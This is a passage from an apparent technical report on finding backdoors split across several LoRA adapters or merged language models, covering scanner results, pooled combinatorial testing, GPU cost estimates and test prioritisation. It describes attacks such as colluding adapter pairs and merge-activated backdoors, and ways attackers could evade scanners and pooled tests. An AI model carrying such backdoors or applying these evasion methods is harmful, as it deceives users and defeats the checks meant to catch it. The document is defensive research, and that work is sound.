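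The MergeBackdoor result is easier to follow up than Ding's because Wang and colleagues published their trained models. Other researchers could run newer weight scanners on these models to find out whether learning to ignore a trigger leaves a trace in the weights. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues report trying this.

### Running one part

A behavioral test loads one component and examines the model's answers to prompts. If the backdoor needs a trigger, some prompts have to resemble it, as with the behavioral detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, and each extra prompt adds computation. A related method, MNTD, runs the model on queries and passes its internal responses to a classifier trained on examples to recognize backdoored models. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, MNTD was right 88% of the time on movie reviews but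 only 51% of the time when the model had to follow general instructions.

For Ding's adapters, choosing the prompts is easy, since ordinary harmful requests are enough, but no prompt can stand in for the missing adapter.

A tester can still compare a component with its parent, the unmodified model it came from, by giving both the same harmful requests and the same capability test. This takes little effort and requires no theory about the backdoor. It would expose several of the models that Li and colleagues altered, because those had become clearly less safe or less capable. For their Llama 2 chat model, 50 harmful requests would probably be enough, since a tester would expect about 13 harmful answers from the altered model and one or two from its parent.

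Their best-disguised model, Tulu 3, would be much harder to catch. It gave only about six more harmful answers than its parent on the full set of 520 requests, which could easily be chance, and a tester might attribute its small loss of ability to ordinary fine-tuning. Ding's adapters and Wang and colleagues' separate models would probably also pass, because their scores stayed close to normal. Comparing a model with its parent mainly catches careless attackers and those whose method damages the model.

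Benign fine-tuning can also change a model's safety, so the parent model isn't always the best standard for comparison. Paul trained ten benign adapters to compare against. The model complied with an average of 11.2% of harmful requests when using these, compared with 26.6% when using the adapters trained to give harmful answers. A platform that hosts many adapters could compare each new one with others for the same base model and task to see how much change is normal.

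### Training a scanner on halves

The scanners in these studies were trained mostly on adapters that contain a complete backdoor, often a simple rule linking a trigger to a response. Half of a split backdoor may not contain such a rule, and Ding's pair has no trigger. High accuracy on ordinary poisoned adapters is therefore little evidence of how well a scanner would detect half of a split backdoor.

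A coordinated pair might have a recognizable trace. Both members of Ding's pair were trained to refuse in the same words, and each model in a MergeBackdoor pair was trained to ignore a trigger. Few honest developers would train a model in these ways. A defender could use the published methods to make many such pairs, mix them with clean adapters, and train a scanner to tell them apart. The experiment might take fairly little work, since PEFTGuard needed only 100 training adapters to reach 97% on a familiar attack. No published study seems to have tried it.

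The defender could also look for a relationship between two components. In Li and colleagues' attack, the two changes are H + R and H − R, the harmful change with opposite masks. If R is three times as large as H and unrelated to it in direction, the cosine similarity between the two changes is

(1² − 3²) / (1² + 3²) = −0.8.

Unrelated changes usually have a similarity near 0, so −0.8 would stand out. But the attacker could bring the similarity to exactly 0 by making R the same size as H. Ordinary fine-tuning would also obscure the signal, unless the defender could isolate the change by subtracting the original model. Nobody has reported this test on Li and colleagues' models.

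Attackers could also train against a scanner that learned to recognize halves of a split backdoor. Sun and colleagues tested attackers who built their own copy of PEFTGuard and altered backdoored adapters until the copy accepted them. With one method, every altered adapter also got past the original scanner and kept a normal accuracy of about 97%, but the backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100% to 46%. With a gentler version of the same method, 65% of the adapters got past, and the backdoor worked 79% of the time. The researchers consider these drops in success rate a substantial setback for the attacker, but a backdoor that works 79% of the time is still useful to one. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested attackers who knew about their scanners.

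| Method | What it examines | Evidence on split backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral statistics, including Z-PEFT | Size and shape of the weight update | No published test |
| PEFTGuard | Full weight updates | Labeled both of Ding's Llama 3 adapters benign |
| SafeLoRA | Direction of the update relative to safety training | Scores of Ding's adapters fell between benign and harmful, without clear separation |
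| Trigger reconstruction | Small input changes that control the output | Neural Cleanse weakened many split triggers in models that already had every piece |
| Detectors in Wang and colleagues' test | Models before and after merging | Failed to identify the separate MergeBackdoor models |
| Behavioral tests | Answers to chosen prompts | Ding's single adapters refused about as often as the base model |
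| Comparison with the parent | Changes in safety and ability | Would expose several of Li and colleagues' models, but not Ding's adapters |

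## How many combinations would have to be tested together?

If scanners can't recognize the halves of a split backdoor separately, someone has to run the halves together, usually without knowing which components they are. Let C(N, k) be the number of ways to choose k components from N. For pairs,

C(N, 2) = N(N − 1)/2.

A collection of 10,000 adapters contains 49,995,000 pairs, about 167 billion sets of three and about 416 trillion sets of four. A tester can shorten the work by putting many adapters into one test. How much this helps depends on how many adapters a model can run at once before the hidden behavior fades or the model stops working.

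### How many adapters share a base model?

Two adapters can act together only if both fit the same base model, so N should count only adapters that share one. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories. They don't all fit one model, so fewer than the 12 billion possible pairs could act together. On November 24, 2026, Kliukovkin listed the adapters on Hugging Face Hub for seven widely used language models and found 8,530. These form 36 million pairs if we ignore which model each adapter fits. If the seven groups were equally large, each would have about 1,219 adapters and 742,000 pairs, for a total of 5.2 million pairs that share a model.

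Other counts are similar. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 usable adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and 1,956 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which makes 458,403 and 1,911,990 pairs. So 10,000 adapters is high for one language model today. Image generators may come closer to that number. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models and found that the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most direct descendants, which can include adapters, fine-tuned models and compressed copies. The collections are also growing. Hugging Face (2026) reported that its number of model repositories had nearly doubled, and doubling N roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

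Many published adapters wouldn't work in a given model. *Audit Before You Merge* checked a random sample of 80 adapters from two model families against a specified base model, and only six passed. Of those that loaded, 66% were made for a different base, sometimes another version of the same model, and another 18% had updates close to zero. If the same share of 10,000 adapters passed, 750 would remain, which makes 280,875 pairs. Adapters made for a different base aren't necessarily safe, but they belong in the count for that base.

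A company can also count only the adapters it uses. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes an unnamed company with hundreds of adapters. Five hundred adapters for one base model would form 124,750 pairs.

### One test for the whole collection

A pool is the set of components in one joint test. Suppose the hidden behavior appears whenever both halves are in the pool, whatever else is in it. One test of all 10,000 adapters would then show whether the collection contains a bad pair.

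Identifying the pair takes more tests. Each test has two possible results, so 25 tests can distinguish at most 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities. There are more pairs than that, so the tester needs at least 26 tests.

A simple method comes close to this minimum. The tester numbers the adapters from 1 to 10,000 and tests the first 5,000 together. If the hidden behavior appears, both halves are among them. If not, at least one half has a higher number, so the tester tries the first 7,500. By halving the remaining range each time, the tester needs at most 14 tests to find the shortest run of adapters, starting from number 1, that contains the whole pair. The last adapter in that run must be one of the halves. The tester then keeps it in every pool and searches for its partner in the same way, which takes at most 14 more tests. The total is at most 28 tests for a pair and 14k for a backdoor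 with k parts. Three parts would take at most 42 tests, compared with a theoretical minimum of 38.

This is a variant of group testing, which the economist Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for screening US Army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests them individually only if the mixture is positive. One infected sample makes the mixture positive, but a split backdoor shows up only when both parts are in the same group, so the tester can't simply divide the adapters into two groups and test each one. About half the time, the two parts would end up in different groups, and both groups would look clean.

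### Pools of limited size

No model could usefully run 10,000 adapters at once. Let m be the size of the largest pool in which a bad pair still reveals itself. A pool of m adapters contains C(m, 2) pairs, so covering every pair takes at least

C(N, 2) / C(m, 2)

pools. The table gives this minimum for 10,000 adapters, and the corresponding minimum for sets of three.

| Adapters per pool | Pools to cover every pair | Pools to cover every set of three |
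|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49,995,000 | Impossible |
| 6 | 3,333,000 | 8.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,111,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 30 | 114,932 | 41 million |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1.03 million |

If the collection is clean, no choice of tests can get below these numbers. Two adapters that have never been tested in the same pool could still be the two halves of a backdoor, however many other tests came back negative.

A covering design is a list of pools in which every pair appears at least once. For nine adapters and pools of three, one can be built by arranging the numbers 1 to 9 in order in a three-by-three square. The rows and columns give six pools. The diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, give six more: 1-5-9, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7, 1-6-8 and 2-4-9. Each pool contains three pairs, and 12 × 3 = 36, the number of pairs among nine adapters, so every pair appears exactly once.

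The same idea works for 10,000 adapters. Give each position in a larger square two coordinates, x and y, from 0 to 100. The pools are the columns and the lines

y = ax + b,

where only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Because 101 is prime, any two positions lie on exactly one line. Mathematicians call this an affine plane of order 101. It has 10,201 positions and 10,302 lines (including the columns), with 101 positions on each.

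With 10,000 adapters, 201 positions stay empty. If these are the positions where x or y is 0, two lines have no adapters and every other line has 99 or 100. This gives 10,300 pools of at most 100 adapters, which is 2% more pools than the minimum in the table.

Keeping a tested collection up to date is easier. A new adapter has to share a pool with each of the 10,000 old ones, which takes 102 pools if each holds the new adapter and up to 99 old ones. This checks only pairs, so it could miss a backdoor split across the new adapter and two old ones.

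### How large can a pool be?

Merges of 20 or 30 adapters have been usable. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that selects and merges 20, and Liu and colleagues tried several methods with 30. Average quality can improve as a merge grows. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prediction error kept falling as the researchers merged more specialized models, although most of the gain came from the first five or six. But a tester needs the effect of one particular pair to survive the merge, and good average quality doesn't guarantee that.

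Liu and colleagues' results show that averaging adapters can quickly dilute the effect of one of them. They trained an adapter for each of 62 tasks, which raised average accuracy by 19 points, from 46.7% to 65.7%. Adding the adapter trained for the task to an average of 30 randomly chosen public adapters raised accuracy by only 4.0 points, from 49.6% to 53.6%. Averaging the entire collection of 958 was computationally feasible, but adding the task's adapter to that average raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

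The effect of a split pair may fade even faster. In the earlier example of a backdoor created by merging, one model supplied a weight a = 4, the other supplied b = 4, and the effect was a × b. In an equal average of m models in which no other model changes those two weights, each is 4/m, so the effect is

16/m².

This is 4 when only the two models are merged, 0.16 in a pool of 10 models, and 0.0016 in a pool of 100. A tester who averages 100 models would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

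The tester can also add the adapters at full strength instead of averaging them. The pair then keeps its strength, but the other adapters disturb the model. If all the updates are equally large and unrelated in direction, the size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. In a pool of six, the four other adapters then add up to an update twice as large as a single adapter's. In a pool of 100, the other 98 add up to an update nearly ten times as large as a single adapter's, which could overwhelm the pair or break the model.

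There is little direct evidence on how bad pairs behave in larger pools. The image-generator pairs in *LoRango* still worked on most images with four unrelated adapters loaded, so testing six adapters together seems feasible for image generators. Ding didn't report such a test for language models. When Chen and colleagues merged seven models at full strength, the merged model complied with most harmful requests even without the trigger. A tester would have known something was wrong but had no clear sign of which component was responsible.

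Covering every pair among 1,219 adapters takes 742,371 tests if each pair is tested separately, or at least 49,492 if adapters are tested in pools of six. The systems Kliukovkin reviewed mostly keep many adapters ready and apply one to each request, so adapters in memory together don't necessarily act together. Ten research teams had tried 1,000 or more adapters in these systems, but this doesn't show that a test pool could be that large.

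A pooled test can also be wrong by chance. If it reveals a bad pair only 70% of the time, depending on which other adapters are present, the tester can rearrange the adapters at random and repeat the whole design. Three rounds of 10,300 pools would miss a given pair about 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. False alarms add fewer tests. If 1% of the pools in one round raise one, the tester has to search 103 pools for a pair, which takes at most 14 more tests per pool.

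Attackers could make pooling much harder by training a pair of adapters to stay inactive when a third is loaded, much as counterexamples teach a model to ignore incomplete keys. They wouldn't know which adapters a tester would add, but they could train with many different ones. If this worked, only testing the two adapters by themselves would reveal the backdoor, but it also wouldn't work on victims who load other adapters alongside the pair.

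All these counts assume the tester knows how to provoke the hidden behavior and would recognize it. If the pair also needs a trigger, as in MergeBackdoor, and the trigger could be any of 32,000 tokens, testing 10,300 pools would take about 330 million trials.

### Covering arrays for a fixed set of options

The developer of one application has a smaller problem than a repository does. The application might have a fixed set of options, such as two adapters, a document search and a memory of earlier conversations, each of which can be on or off. Four options have 16 configurations, but these five tests include every on/off combination of every two options:

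| Test | Style adapter | Math adapter | Document search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 3 | Off | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | On | Off | Off | Off |

Such a table is called a covering array of strength 2, because it covers all settings of any two options. This one comes from Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*. They also give the exact minimum for any number of on/off options, k. It is the smallest n for which

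k ≤ C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉),

where ⌈n/2⌉ means n/2 rounded up. Since C(5, 3) = 10, six tests are enough for ten options, which have 1,024 configurations.

A covering array, unlike a covering design, also includes tests with certain options off. This matters when one option can hide the effect of others. Suppose the two adapters form a bad pair, but the document search prevents the harmful behavior. Only test 1 has both adapters on, and the search is on there too, so the five tests miss the problem.

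A covering array of strength 3 includes all eight on/off settings of any three options, so at least one test has both adapters on and the search off. For four options, the eight tests with an even number of options on are enough. If up to h other options can each hide the pair, the developer needs strength 2 + h.

For ten options, strength 3 takes 12 tests. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) uses an inequality that explains why there can't be fewer. Any such set of tests splits into those with the tenth option on and those with it off. Each group has to cover every pair among the other nine options, which takes six tests, so the total is at least 12. A known array has exactly 12 tests.

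In principle, the formula for pairs would give 17 tests for 10,000 adapters. But the standard construction turns on nearly half the options in a typical test, and all of them in one test. That may be reasonable for ten features of an application, but not for thousands of adapters. Limiting each pool to 100 adapters is the only reason the number of tests rises from 17 to at least 10,100.

Options with more than two values need more tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule excludes two of the 36 configurations, and nine tests cover every allowed pair of values. At least nine are needed, because each test covers only one of the nine pairings of operating system and browser. By the same reasoning, an application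 that can use any of seven base models with any of 20 document collections needs at least 140 tests.

Rules about which options fit together also make the smallest set of tests harder to find. Serra and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In practice, it is often manageable. In *How Low Can We Go?* (2025), Krupke, Perk and colleagues found a set of tests and proved it was the smallest possible for 63% of 47 configurable software systems, one of which had 1,179 options. A defender doesn't need the smallest set, as long as the tests cover every allowed pair.

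### Hardware Trojans

Hiess and Kampel list hardware testing among the uses of covering arrays. These arrays can also help find hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. Like a backdoor with several keys, a Trojan may stay inactive until certain input bits have certain values.

Suppose that a chip takes 128 bits of input, and that a Trojan acts when eight of them have the right values. The tester knows neither which bits nor which values, so there are

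C(128, 8) × 2⁸ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁴

possible triggers. A random input activates any one of them with probability 1/256. After n random inputs, the expected number of triggers that none of the inputs has activated is

3.7 × 10¹⁴ × (255/256)ⁿ,

which falls below 1 when n is about 8,600. There must therefore be some list of about 8,600 inputs that activates every possible eight-bit trigger, although the chip has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible inputs.

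Covering arrays work so well here because each input sets all 128 bits at once and the other 120 bits don't interfere with the Trojan. Adapters have neither advantage. Even on a chip, though, the method soon becomes impractical as triggers get longer. To cover every setting of any k bits, a list needs at least 2ᵏ inputs, which is 256 for eight bits, 4.3 billion for 32, and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. The attacker needs only a few dozen more logic gates to check 64 bits instead of eight. A particular sequence of inputs can also trigger a Trojan, and a list of separate inputs might never contain that sequence.

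### Does the rule of six apply to attacks?

Software testers seldom cover combinations of more than six settings, because few known faults depend on more than that. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports in which testing every pair of settings could detect over 70% of faults, and testing every set of three about 90%. In another study, testing every set of six was enough to detect nearly all faults.

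This rule describes accidental faults. A programmer is unlikely to create one that needs seven unrelated settings at once, but an attacker who knows that testers stop at six can deliberately use seven. The fault reports may also understate how many complicated faults exist, since a fault that needs 20 settings might never be triggered and so never be reported.

Methods that predict the results of larger combinations from smaller ones have a similar weakness. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurate image and text classifiers remain under changes such as blur, brightness and zoom. If a classifier gets 90%, 80% and 70% of images right under three separate changes, and the changes act independently, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right under all three. Real changes often interact, so *TESTIFAI* trains a second model on the results for one and two changes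 and uses it to predict the results for three and four. The second model's overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier.

A split backdoor with three parts is designed to defeat this kind of prediction. If every part and every pair behaves normally, those results give a model trained on them no basis for predicting that the full set will be harmful. Arif and colleagues studied ordinary disturbances, for which the smaller tests usually contain useful evidence.

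The number of parts an attacker can use in practice depends on who combines them. Someone who controls the input to a chip can supply a 64-bit trigger directly. A backdoor split across adapters requires the victim to load every part, and few people load many adapters. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 77.7% of requests to an image-generation service used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used several. The latency measurements included only 43 requests with four adapters, ten with five and six with six. On a service like this, testing pairs and sets of three would cover most of the combinations people use, although an attacker could split a backdoor across more adapters.

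Automatic merging could change that. *LoRA on the Go* chooses its 20 adapters separately for each input, so users may run large combinations that they never selected. Twenty adapters form 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 38,760 sets of six, and nobody knows which 20 will be merged until the input arrives.

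## What does one joint test cost, and which combinations come first?

The effort needed to check a collection is the number of joint tests multiplied by the effort each test takes. One test can take very little. If the hidden behavior needs no trigger and appears on most harmful requests, as with Ding's adapters, a tester who has loaded the right pair will usually see it within two prompts.

### How many prompts does a test need?

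Let p be the share of the tester's prompts on which the assembled model fails, for example by giving a harmful answer. If the prompts are independent, the model answers all n of them safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability has to be at most 0.01, so

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

The tester needs 2 prompts if the model fails on 90% of prompts, 21 if it fails on 20%, 90 if it fails on 5%, and 459 if it fails on 1%. The choice of prompts also matters. If an attacker removed refusals on only one topic, the failure rate p would be close to zero for a tester whose prompts never touch that topic.

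Clean models sometimes fail too, so a single failure is weak evidence of a backdoor. The Mistral chat model in Li and colleagues' experiments gave harmful answers to 25% of requests before they altered it, and ten prompts would draw at least one harmful answer from such a model 94% of the time. The tester therefore has to take the combination's failure rate and subtract the rate at which its components fail separately. Measuring that separate rate takes one test per component, which adds only 10,000 tests to the 50 million for all pairs of 10,000 adapters. If the tester uses the same prompts and automatic judge throughout, the subtraction also removes most of the judge's mistakes.

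In practice, the tester can raise an alarm only after several failures. The table gives three examples.

| Clean pairs fail on | The bad pair fails on | Prompts | Alarm at | Chance of catching the bad pair | Clean pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2 | 1 failure | 99% | None |
| 3% | 90% | 5 | 3 failures | 99% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 85% | 13 | 8 failures | 99% | 0.6% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.6% across 50 million pairs would still produce about 280,000 false alarms, but a second round of 13 new prompts would clear nearly all of them and add less than 1% to the total amount of testing. Small increases in the failure rate are much harder to detect when clean pairs already fail often. To tell a pair that fails on 30% of prompts from clean pairs that fail on 25%, with a 1% error rate in each direction, a tester needs about 1,700 prompts, compared with 90 for an increase from 0%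 to 5%.

An increase doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since merging can weaken refusals by accident. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the combination.

### From seconds to dollars

Suppose one test takes 30 seconds on one GPU, including the time to load the adapters and judge the answers, and a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent. All pairs of 10,000 adapters then take

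49,995,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 417,000 GPU-hours,

or about $830,000. All sets of three take about 1.4 billion GPU-hours, or $2.8 billion. Testing one new upload with each of the 10,000 existing adapters takes about 83 GPU-hours, or $167.

Thirty seconds seems enough for short answers. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a defense that samples a model's output many times and needs only the first ten tokens of each answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, ten outputs for one prompt took 0.67 seconds as a batch and 2.78 seconds one at a time. At the slower speed, 90 outputs would take about 25 seconds. A tester can often judge an answer from its opening words. In the sample conversations in *Colluding LoRA*, refusals begin with an apology or "I cannot", and harmful answers begin with "Sure". A tester who has to read whole answers, for instance to find insecure code, would need more time.

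The $2 price is between the current prices of older and newer GPUs. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists October marketplace rates of $0.97 an hour for Nvidia's L40S, $1.35 for the A100 and $2.73 for the faster H100. The H100's price also depends on the measure used. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By November 28, the implied price was $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

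| GPU and hourly price | All pairs | All sets of three | One new upload, pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S, $0.97 | $404,000 | $1.3 billion | $81 |
| A100, $1.35 | $562,000 | $1.9 billion | $112 |
| Assumed price, $2.00 | $833,000 | $2.8 billion | $167 |
| H100, $2.95 | $1.23 million | $4.1 billion | $246 |

The table assumes 30 seconds on every GPU, which overstates the H100's cost because it would finish sooner. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. A repository that could afford 417,000 GPU-hours might still struggle to find 1,000 GPUs available for 17 days.

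### Is exhaustive testing intractable?

Testing all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets of 10,000 adapters is computationally intractable, as Ding says, but nearly all of those subsets contain thousands of adapters, which no one would load together. Ding's experiments suggest that an attacker does best with two or three.

For pairs, the claim is wrong in practice. A large company could pay $830,000, and pooling several adapters in each test might reduce the cost. The main uncertainty is how the victim will combine the adapters. A test at full strength could miss a pair designed for averaging, and vice versa, so a careful repository would test both settings and pay about $1.7 million.

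For sets of three, the claim is fair at this size, since testing them all would take 158 years on 1,000 GPUs. Keeping up with new uploads would also be impractical, because each one would need testing with each of the 49,995,000 existing pairs, which would cost about $830,000.

Testing every combination is more feasible for smaller collections. Liu and colleagues found 958 usable adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. Testing all pairs of these would cost about $7,600, all sets of three about $2.4 million, and all sets of four roughly $580 million. A determined repository operator could therefore test all sets of three for a single popular language model today, but probably not for much longer if the collection keeps growing.

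### Adding a search for the trigger

All these budgets apply only if ordinary harmful requests reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the RogueMerge attack, note that a tester who tries the same kind of prompts as the attacker will measure the attacker's success rate. If the behavior also needs a trigger, the tester's prompts no longer match the attacker's, so the tester has to find the trigger first. For a split backdoor, the tester has to repeat that search for every combination.

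Published searches take anywhere from minutes to almost a day per model. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports an average of 336 seconds for AMDET, a detector for models that handle both images and text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT, a scanner for language models, needed at most 2,395 seconds in its original evaluation. When the same paper tested BAIT on models that write code, it had to stop the scanner after six hours per model to limit the running time. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several methods took from 8 to 1,400 minutes on one A100, for a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

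The next table applies these times to 10,000 adapters, assuming one GPU at $2 an hour.

| Test | Time per combination | All pairs | One new upload | One assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger needed | 30 seconds | $833,000 | $167 | 2 cents |
| AMDET, average | 336 seconds | $9.3 million | $1,870 | 19 cents |
| BAIT, slowest original scan | 2,395 seconds | $67 million | $13,300 | $1.33 |
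| BAIT, at the time limit | 6 hours | $600 million | $120,000 | $12 |
| Slowest method in *CSO-LLM* | 1,400 minutes | $2.3 billion | $467,000 | $47 |

With an unknown trigger, then, even pairs can become too expensive for a repository. The cost for one assembled system stays small throughout.

Longer triggers take longer to find, but less so than a search of every combination of words would suggest. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a search that scores every token in the vocabulary, keeps the ten best, and tries to extend each of them by one token at a time. If the first scan takes time T, reaching a trigger of J tokens takes about

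T + 10T × (2 + 3 + … + J).

That is 21T for two tokens and 51T for three. The method relies on the partial signal that a single correct token can give. If an attacker has suppressed that signal, the search may discard the correct token in the first round.

BAIT avoids this difficulty by searching for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger, so a second key doesn't multiply the number of candidates. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on ordinary backdoors and on composite ones with one key in the system prompt and another in the user's message. For a backdoor split between adapters or models, the search would have to run on the assembled system because only that contains all the malicious weights. The method suits attacks that produce a fixed text, but a backdoor that only removes refusals has no such text to find.

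Another approach, used by Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, is to let the model write freely and hope that it reproduces some of its poisoned training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms would be rare across a repository.

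Free writing can also reveal very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted texts from a model with a different backdoor, and only one was related to that backdoor. At that rate, by the same formula, a tester would need about 2,360 texts for a 99% chance of seeing one related text. That text might not contain the trigger, and the one in the experiment would not have activated the backdoor.

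Reading the trigger from the weights may be faster. In one example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the method ranked one of the trigger's four tokens first out of 49,152, without any information about the phrase or its length. An auditor could then try likely completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. For a split backdoor, the auditor would probably have to apply the method to the combined weights. If the trigger has keys in several places, finding one token might not lead to the others.

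### The repository and the deployer

A repository has to consider every combination somebody might assemble, but a deployer (the person or company running the finished system) only has to test the one in use. At 30 seconds per test, a million deployers who each checked one system would need about 8,300 GPU-hours in total, 2% of what the repository needs for all pairs. Their tests would also cover any sets of four or five adapters in use.

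The deployer also has better information, because it can test with the real merge weights, numerical precision and system prompt, which a repository's operator has to guess. Testing one system thoroughly takes little money or time. A six-hour trigger search costs $12. Sending 459 harmful requests, enough to notice a 1% failure rate where clean systems never fail, would take about two minutes at the slower speed in *Probe before You Talk*.

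The result holds only for the system as tested. Replacing an adapter, changing its strength, updating the base model or storing the weights in fewer bits can each activate a backdoor that was inactive before, so the deployer has to repeat the test after each of these changes. With one change a week, a year of 30-second tests costs less than a dollar, and a year of six-hour searches costs about $620. Retesting after each change works less well for systems that choose adapters or documents separately for each request, because there is no single combination to test beforehand.

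Many deployers won't run the test themselves. Someone who downloads two adapters for a hobby project may not have a set of harmful requests to test with or know how to judge the answers. A repository can test once for all these users, so it still makes sense for it to check the combinations they are most likely to load.

### Which combinations to test first

A sensible order ranks combinations by the expected number of people affected, which is the number of users multiplied by the chance that the combination is malicious. Suppose a popular pair has 10,000 users and a one in a million chance of being malicious. The expected number of people affected is 0.01. Suppose another pair has only 50 users, but one stranger published both halves and recommends using them together, and the chance that it is malicious is one in a thousand. The expected number is 0.05, so the second pair should be tested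 first. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but rough guesses are enough to rank most combinations.

Ding expects attackers to present their adapters as a suite of complementary tools, or to recommend them together in the documentation. A repository can search its model pages for these recommendations and test each set as described, including the suggested strengths. This is also the only practical way to test larger sets. A recommended set of five has 26 combinations of two or more adapters, which take 13 minutes to test.

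**Adapters from the same uploader.** In the published attacks on adapters and merged models, the attacker prepares both halves. If 2,000 accounts had each uploaded five adapters, the repository could test every combination of two or more adapters within each account for about $870. Real accounts vary more in size, but even the 124,750 pairs in an account with 500 adapters would cost only about $2,100 to test. An attacker can evade these tests by uploading the halves from separate accounts. Jointly testing adapters uploaded in the same week would catch some of these cases, until attackers learned to space out their uploads.

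**Popular components and merges.** A repository could take the 200 most downloaded adapters for a base model and test all 19,900 pairs for about $330, or all 1.3 million sets of three for about $22,000. But download counts don't show which adapters people combine. Zhang and colleagues point out that people choose models to merge for their abilities, and cite a Japanese math model whose developers combined community models skilled in Japanese and in mathematical reasoning. Strong models with complementary skills are therefore good candidates, and so are the exact recipes of published merges.

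An attacker who knows this order can try to avoid early testing by using separate accounts, not mentioning the connection between the halves, and picking unpopular tasks. But each of these choices also makes a victim less likely to load both halves. If a user picked two of 10,000 adapters at random, the chance of picking a particular pair would be about one in 50 million.

The repository can then test the remaining pairs as its budget allows. It should also test new uploads against the popular adapters immediately, which takes 100 minutes and costs about $3 for 200 adapters.

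### How often do people combine components?

*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* reports that, on one image-generation service, about 7% of the requests that used any adapter used more than one. Habits may differ for language models. As signs that merging is popular, Zhang and colleagues note that merged models regularly lead the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and that some companies now sell merging as a service. Neither sign shows how many people run merged models or which models they merge.

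A repository could fill much of this gap by checking its own records for accounts that download two adapters for the same base model within a few days. A hosting service can check which adapters its customers load together. Either set of records would improve the order of testing more than further guesses about attackers would.

The split backdoors described so far come from researchers' experiments, so they don't indicate how often real attackers use the technique. A shortage of reported incidents wouldn't show that attacks are rare, because a repository that tests uploads one at a time would accept both halves of a well-made split backdoor, and a victim who noticed harmful answers might blame the base model or an accidental effect of merging.

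Random sampling gives only a weak estimate of how many pairs are bad. Suppose a repository's operators test 100,000 random pairs, at a cost of about $1,700, and find nothing. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 pairs are bad. In a collection of 50 million pairs, up to about 1,500 could still be bad.

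## What protects an assembled system when its parts cannot be cleared?

A joint test covers only the combination tested, and some systems choose new adapters or documents for every request. A deployer who can't clear the parts can still change how they are combined, repair the result, or monitor it while it runs. Researchers have tried most of these defenses only on backdoors contained in one component. For merging defenses, the main exception is a study by Li and colleagues. They tested several on their TrojanMerge model pairs, which hide a harmful change under masks that cancel out when a user merges the two models.

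### Merging with safety as a goal

Safety-Aware Merging, a method from 2024, uses both safety-related and ordinary examples to choose how much weight each model gets. When Li and colleagues applied it to TrojanMerge models, it moved toward a weight of 1 for one model and 0 for the other. The attack keeps each model fairly safe alone but makes the mixture dangerous, so one would expect the safest weights to be at these extremes. Even with a 90/10 weighting, the merged Mistral pair gave harmful answers about twice as often as either model alone.

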